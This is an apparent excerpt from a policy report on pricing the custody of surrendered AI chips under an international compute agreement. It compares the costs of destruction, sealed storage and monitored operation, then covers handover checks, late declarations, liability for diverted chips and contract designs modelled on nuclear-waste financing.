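A custodian has to pay when it takes in a chip, in each year of custody, and when it destroys the chip. If destruction comes after T years, the price is:

**price per chip = (1 + risk premium) × [intake cost + the sum, over years t = 1 to T, of (yearly custody cost ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t) + closing cost ÷ (1 + discount rate)^T]**

Suppose an owner surrenders 100,000 H100s. The custodian could gather them in one guarded store, erase their drives and shred them within a year. Shredding 2,000 chips a day would take only 50 working days, but the price allows for a full year of guarding. The custodian could also keep the chips sealed in that store for ten years before shredding them. Or the chips could keep working for ten years in ten data centres of 10,000 chips each, with inspectors always on site, and then be shredded.

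The example assumes a discount rate of 3% above inflation, since the costs are in today's prices. This is a more optimistic assumption about returns than the 1% in Belgium's nuclear price. The risk premium of 35% is close to Germany's, but it is only a placeholder because chip storage has no record of cost overruns to base it on.

| Cost per chip | Value used | Assumed range |
|---|---|---|
| Transport to the store | $25 | $25 to $150 |
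| Erasing one drive | $20 | $7 to $40 |
| Store building and guards, per year | $20 | $10 to $60 |
| Inspectors at one store of 100,000 chips, per year | $25 | $8 to $80 |
| Inspectors at a data centre of 10,000 chips, per year | $250 | $80 to $800 |
| Monitoring equipment at a data centre | $100 | $50 to $500 |
| Destruction | $10 | $7 to $100 |

Commercial prices give some evidence of what the cheaper tasks would cost. *Shredding Services* (2026), a bid sheet from the Hillsborough County Sheriff's Office in Florida, lists hard-drive destruction at $6.50 per drive. GSA Advantage, the US government's purchasing catalogue, lists rates of $15 and $20 plus a charge for each visit. None of these prices includes an international witness, and all are for drives, which are easier to replace and less tempting to steal than AI chips.

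The range for inspectors comes from their pay. Uppsala University (2026) reports that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Ten inspectors paid $80,000 each would cost $80 per chip per year at a site with 10,000 chips, before overheads. If two of the ten were engineers paid $3 million each and the other eight cost $250,000 each, the figure would be $800. A custodian might need such engineers to tell permitted work from banned training, but not to check warehouse seals.

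Any estimate of the cost of monitoring equipment is a guess. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

Selling the scrap could cover some of the cost of destruction, though the example counts scrap as worth nothing. Under the State of South Carolina's *Contract Pricing*, a recycling contract, the recycler pays public bodies 60 cents a pound for intact servers but only 1 to 3 cents for loose electronics such as boards and chips. An eight-chip server with an assumed weight of 300 pounds would bring in about $22 per chip intact and at most about $1 per chip at the lower rates. A ban on reselling parts could therefore cost more than the shredding.

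### The price of each option

| Per chip, in today's money | Destruction within a year | Ten years of sealed storage | Ten years of monitored operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $98 | $436 | $2,255 |
| **Price with a 35% premium** | **$133** | **$589** | **$3,044** |
| Cost if custody lasts 20 years | No change | $720 | $3,836 |
| Cost if everything costs half as much again | $148 | $654 | $3,382 |
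| Cost if both happen | $148 | $1,080 | $5,754 |
| Price with all inputs at the low or high end | $76 to $571 | $258 to $1,969 | $1,003 to $10,028 |

For all 100,000 chips, the prices come to about $13 million, $59 million and $304 million. Even the highest is about an eighth of the $2.5 billion the chips would have cost at $25,000 each.

The premium does not fully cover either a 50% cost overrun or an extension to 20 years. The overrun leaves the custodian short by $15 per chip for destruction, $65 for storage and $338 for monitored operation. The extension leads to larger losses because it raises the cost of storage by 65% and of monitored operation by 70%. A custodian that had charged a final price based on ten years would lose $131 on each stored chip and $792 on each chip in monitored operation.

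Overruns of this size are plausible. Adamson (2025), in *A.I.'s Impact on Data Center Infrastructure*, used the preliminary budget for closing a 600-cabinet data centre as a lesson in "how to get it wrong", even though that was an ordinary commercial closure with no foreign inspectors.

### The number of chips at each site matters most

For working chips, the price depends mainly on how many of them share a team of inspectors.

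| H100s at each data centre | Price of ten years of monitored operation, per chip |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $453 |
| 10,000 | $3,044 |
| 1,000 | $28,955 |

At 1,000 chips per site, the price is higher than the chip's original cost. The first figure is somewhat too low because the largest sites would need more inspectors. Merging small sites would therefore save more money than any contract design.

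The price of sealed storage depends most on how many years the chips are stored. The discount rate matters much less than it does for nuclear waste. Using a rate of 1% instead of 3% raises both ten-year prices by about a tenth, but it makes the present value of a nuclear bill due in 50 years about 2.7 times as large. Negotiators of a chip agreement should therefore spend less time on investment returns than the German and Belgian governments did, and more on who pays if the agreement continues.

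### Checking the chips at the handover

A custodian could adapt the acceptance criteria for nuclear waste by requiring intact equipment, complete records and serial numbers that match a register. The register has to exist first, because inspectors cannot notice a missing chip unless they know it should be there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear authorities account for nuclear material.

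Existing US records are not good enough to price this duty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that licence applications and export filings show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, not how many are on site now. Only some foreign data centres, under a special US licensing scheme, have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. A custodian would need similar logs from every owner before the handover.

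A matching sticker does not prove that the chip behind it is real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the identity of anyone who shows them around.

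Testing a random sample catches large frauds but not small ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are fakes, testing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 16 are fakes, inspectors would have to test about 17,000 for the same chance. Even a fraud that small matters, because the draft agreement limits unmonitored groups of chips to 16 H100s. The safest solution is to switch on and test every chip once, at intake.

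A chip agreement should not copy the nuclear rule that the operator keeps a package that fails the acceptance criteria and tries again. Under that rule, a chip with missing paperwork would go back to the owner whose records are in doubt, and a broken chip would go back to someone who might repair it. The custodian should instead take every chip immediately but leave the owner responsible for the extra costs until the problem is solved. Broken chips could go straight to destruction at the lower price.

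### Chips that owners declare late

Belgium's lump sum covers a fixed number of volume credits, and the operator pays a fee for more. A chip contract could similarly cover the chips an owner lists by a deadline and charge extra for any that turn up later. It should identify the covered chips by serial number rather than only set a total. If an owner could deliver any 100,000 chips, it could sell some of its own and deliver broken ones in their place.

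A late fee gives owners a reason to count carefully, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about what they missed. An owner gains from declaring a hidden chip only if:

**compensation − late fee > (1 − chance of discovery) × value of the chip − chance of discovery × penalty**

Suppose the late fee is twice the storage price, or $1,178, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the chip (both are assumptions).

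| Type of chip | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| Worth $25,000, and the state pays no compensation | More than $236,780 |
| Worthless to the owner, and the state pays no compensation | More than $11,780 |
| Worth $25,000, and the state pays its full value | None |

When chips are valuable, compensation therefore affects owners' honesty more than the fee does. The fee matters mainly for old or broken chips, which an owner might otherwise leave in a cupboard.

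The owners a fee would discourage most are probably also the least likely to be discovered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as sites shrink.

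A better rule would charge the normal price for any chip an owner reports voluntarily and reserve the penalty for chips that inspectors find. Governments could also offer a short amnesty in which small owners pay nothing. Waiving the storage price on 100,000 chips would cost a modest $59 million. But paying full value for smuggled chips would reward smugglers, and owners would learn to wait for the next amnesty if a government repeated it.

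### Selling a release or reviewing the price

Germany let its nuclear operators pay a premium to be released from future costs. A chip owner could likewise pay $589 for sealed storage, instead of the expected cost of $436, and owe nothing more. This suits an owner that might soon close, and the state gets the money while the owner still has it.

The release should cover only the agreed ten years. If governments then want to keep the chips for another ten, doing so would cost about $381 more per stored chip at that point, before any premium. The governments that extend the agreement should pay this, because the owner has no say in the decision. Paying would make them compare the value of keeping the chips with the cost of guarding them, a comparison they could skip if a prepaid fund covered the cost.

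Owners should also be able to end storage early. If an owner agrees to have its chips destroyed after five of the ten years, the custodian saves about $205 per chip and could refund most of it. Unlike Belgium's volume credits, which carry no refund, this would encourage owners to remove the danger entirely, provided the custodian pays only after international inspectors certify the destruction.

The alternative to a release is to review the price every few years, as Switzerland and Sweden do for nuclear waste. Regular reviews suit monitoring because its cost could rise or fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in another one to two years. If that cut the cost of inspectors from $250 to $100 per chip halfway through the ten years,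 it would save $687 per chip over the remaining five. An owner charged a final price would already have paid for the inspectors who were no longer needed.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise if it takes less computing power to build a dangerous model, because more people could then break the rules. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips, which cost the most to monitor.

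Reviews only help if the owner can still pay. While the chips are working, the custodian has strong leverage over the owner because it can switch them off. But an owner of sealed chips earns nothing from them and may prefer to abandon them. The chips could serve as security for the debt, since even a five-year-old H100 would normally be worth far more than the storage bill. However, a chip would keep that value only if the agreement allowed someone to use it again.

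### Owners, host states or a shared fund

The case for charging owners is strongest when they keep using their chips, because monitoring is then an operating cost, like electricity. The owner could pay $250 a year for inspectors and leave a deposit of about $305 per chip, rather than paying $3,044 per chip in advance. The deposit would cover one more year of monitoring, followed by transport, erasure and destruction. For 100,000 chips, the owner would deposit about $31 million instead of paying a lump sum of $304 million, and the custodian would still have the money to close the site if the owner failed.

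Charging owners for sealed or destroyed chips is harder to defend, because they bought the chips legally and the government has taken away their use. Where a government has to compensate the owner, it could deduct the cost of custody. For a chip worth $6,300, it would pay $5,711 and keep $589 for storage. This removes the risk that the owner goes bankrupt before paying, but makes surrender slightly less attractive.

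As with chemical weapons, a host state that pays every year has a reason to destroy the chips quickly. But it might also save money by hiring too few guards, and other countries would bear much of the harm if chips went missing. The host state should therefore not be the only one paying for checks on its stores.

A fund shared by treaty members is the best way to pay for those checks, and the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites are funded similarly. The fund could pay the foreign inspectors, while the owner or host state pays for everything else. In the sealed store, inspectors account for about $213 of the expected $436, so the two sides would split the bill almost evenly. The fund should not pay for buildings and guards, because a host state that spends other countries' money has little reason to economise. The fund would depend on contributions every year, so a member could weaken inspections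 by not paying, without openly breaking the agreement.

### Diverted chips

No price can cover the harm from stolen or secretly used chips. A fund could pay the owner of 1,000 missing H100s their $25 million purchase price, but the thieves could still use the chips for banned training. Charging the custodian $25 million would do little to deter a dishonest one, who could sell the chips for about as much. Liability for theft or secret use therefore has to be separate from the storage price.

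Liability should fall on whoever controls the site, because that party chooses the guards and holds the keys. A government should be liable for chips in a sealed store it runs, even if a company still owns them. In a working data centre, the operator should be liable, because inspectors can watch the chips but do not run them. During transport, the sender should remain liable until the receiver has counted the chips and signed for them. Otherwise, each side could blame the other for missing chips.

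US export law shows why ownership alone is a poor guide to responsibility. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the buyer planned to divert them. They must not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable, under a rule that "the law follows the goods". But US investigators may not be able to trace a chip once a foreign company owns it, unless that company's government cooperates.

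A custodian should be held to a stricter rule and face consequences for missing chips whether or not anyone can prove what it knew. Those consequences would have to go beyond money. The coalition could require a full recount, switch off the site's remaining chips and move them elsewhere. Strict liability could tempt a custodian to hide a loss, so the penalty should be much lower if it reports the loss within hours, while the police may still be able to recover the chips.

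This approach works poorly when the custodian is a powerful government, because nobody can fine it or take over its warehouse by force. The other members would have to rely on early warning, which inspectors could provide by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips within a day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar short-notice return requests for exported chips and rate them highly effective, though no export authority uses them yet. They also favour locating chips by how quickly they answer a signal, but that method gives little information about chips in a warehouse.

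Paying the premium should never release an owner from liability for deceit. The EU's carbon storage law makes a similar exception for operators at fault. If an owner hands over replicas, the real chips were already missing when the custodian took charge. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* describes a scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, so the sums involved can be far larger than any storage fee. Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

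### Release, cap or adjustable fund

The table compares what an owner that stays in business would pay for sealed storage under three contracts. With a release, it pays $589 once. With a cap, it pays the expected $436 at the start and tops this up as costs rise, to a limit of $654. With an adjustable fund, there is no limit on what it may have to pay.

| Outcome | Actual cost | Release | Cap | Adjustable fund |
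|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as expected | $436 | $589 | $436 | $436 |
| Costs rise by half | $654 | $589 | $654 | $654 |
| Storage lasts 20 years | $720 | $589 | $654 | $720 |
| Both | $1,080 | $589 | $654 | $1,080 |

The cap looks generous to the owner, which pays less than under a release if all goes well and only slightly more if it does not. A state that offers a cap should charge a fee, as the UK does for waste from new reactors. The cap and the fund also depend on the owner's survival. If costs rise by half, either one is better for the state than a release only if the owner has at least a 70% chance of paying the top-up.

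For sealed storage, a cap suits large companies and a release suits small ones. Amazon or Google will probably still exist in ten years, so the state would lose a valuable claim by releasing them. A small cloud company may not last that long, so the extra $153 today could be worth more than the right to ask it for $218 later. An adjustable fund would in theory protect the state most, but it would leave owners with an unlimited bill for a decision that governments make.

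A full release is the obvious choice for destruction. The work takes weeks, and even a 50% overrun would cost the state only about $15 per chip beyond the price. A cap or fund would cost more to administer than it could save. Companies already sell destruction at standard rates. The data-centre operator Equinix, for example, charges a fixed price per unit for each category of equipment and bills labour separately. The main danger is a false destruction certificate, which the rule on deceit should cover.

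Monitoring needs an adjustable price, because its cost is the hardest to predict and the owner has an income to pay it from. A release would be risky for the state, which with both setbacks would collect $3,044 per chip for a duty costing $5,754, a loss of $271 million on 100,000 chips. But if the fee were fully adjustable, a country whose inspectors work in a rival's data centres could insist on more and more of them until the rival's companies could no longer afford to operate. A yearly limit on fee increases would prevent this. The shared fund would pay for any inspections above the limit, so countries that demand more inspectors would have to help pay for them.
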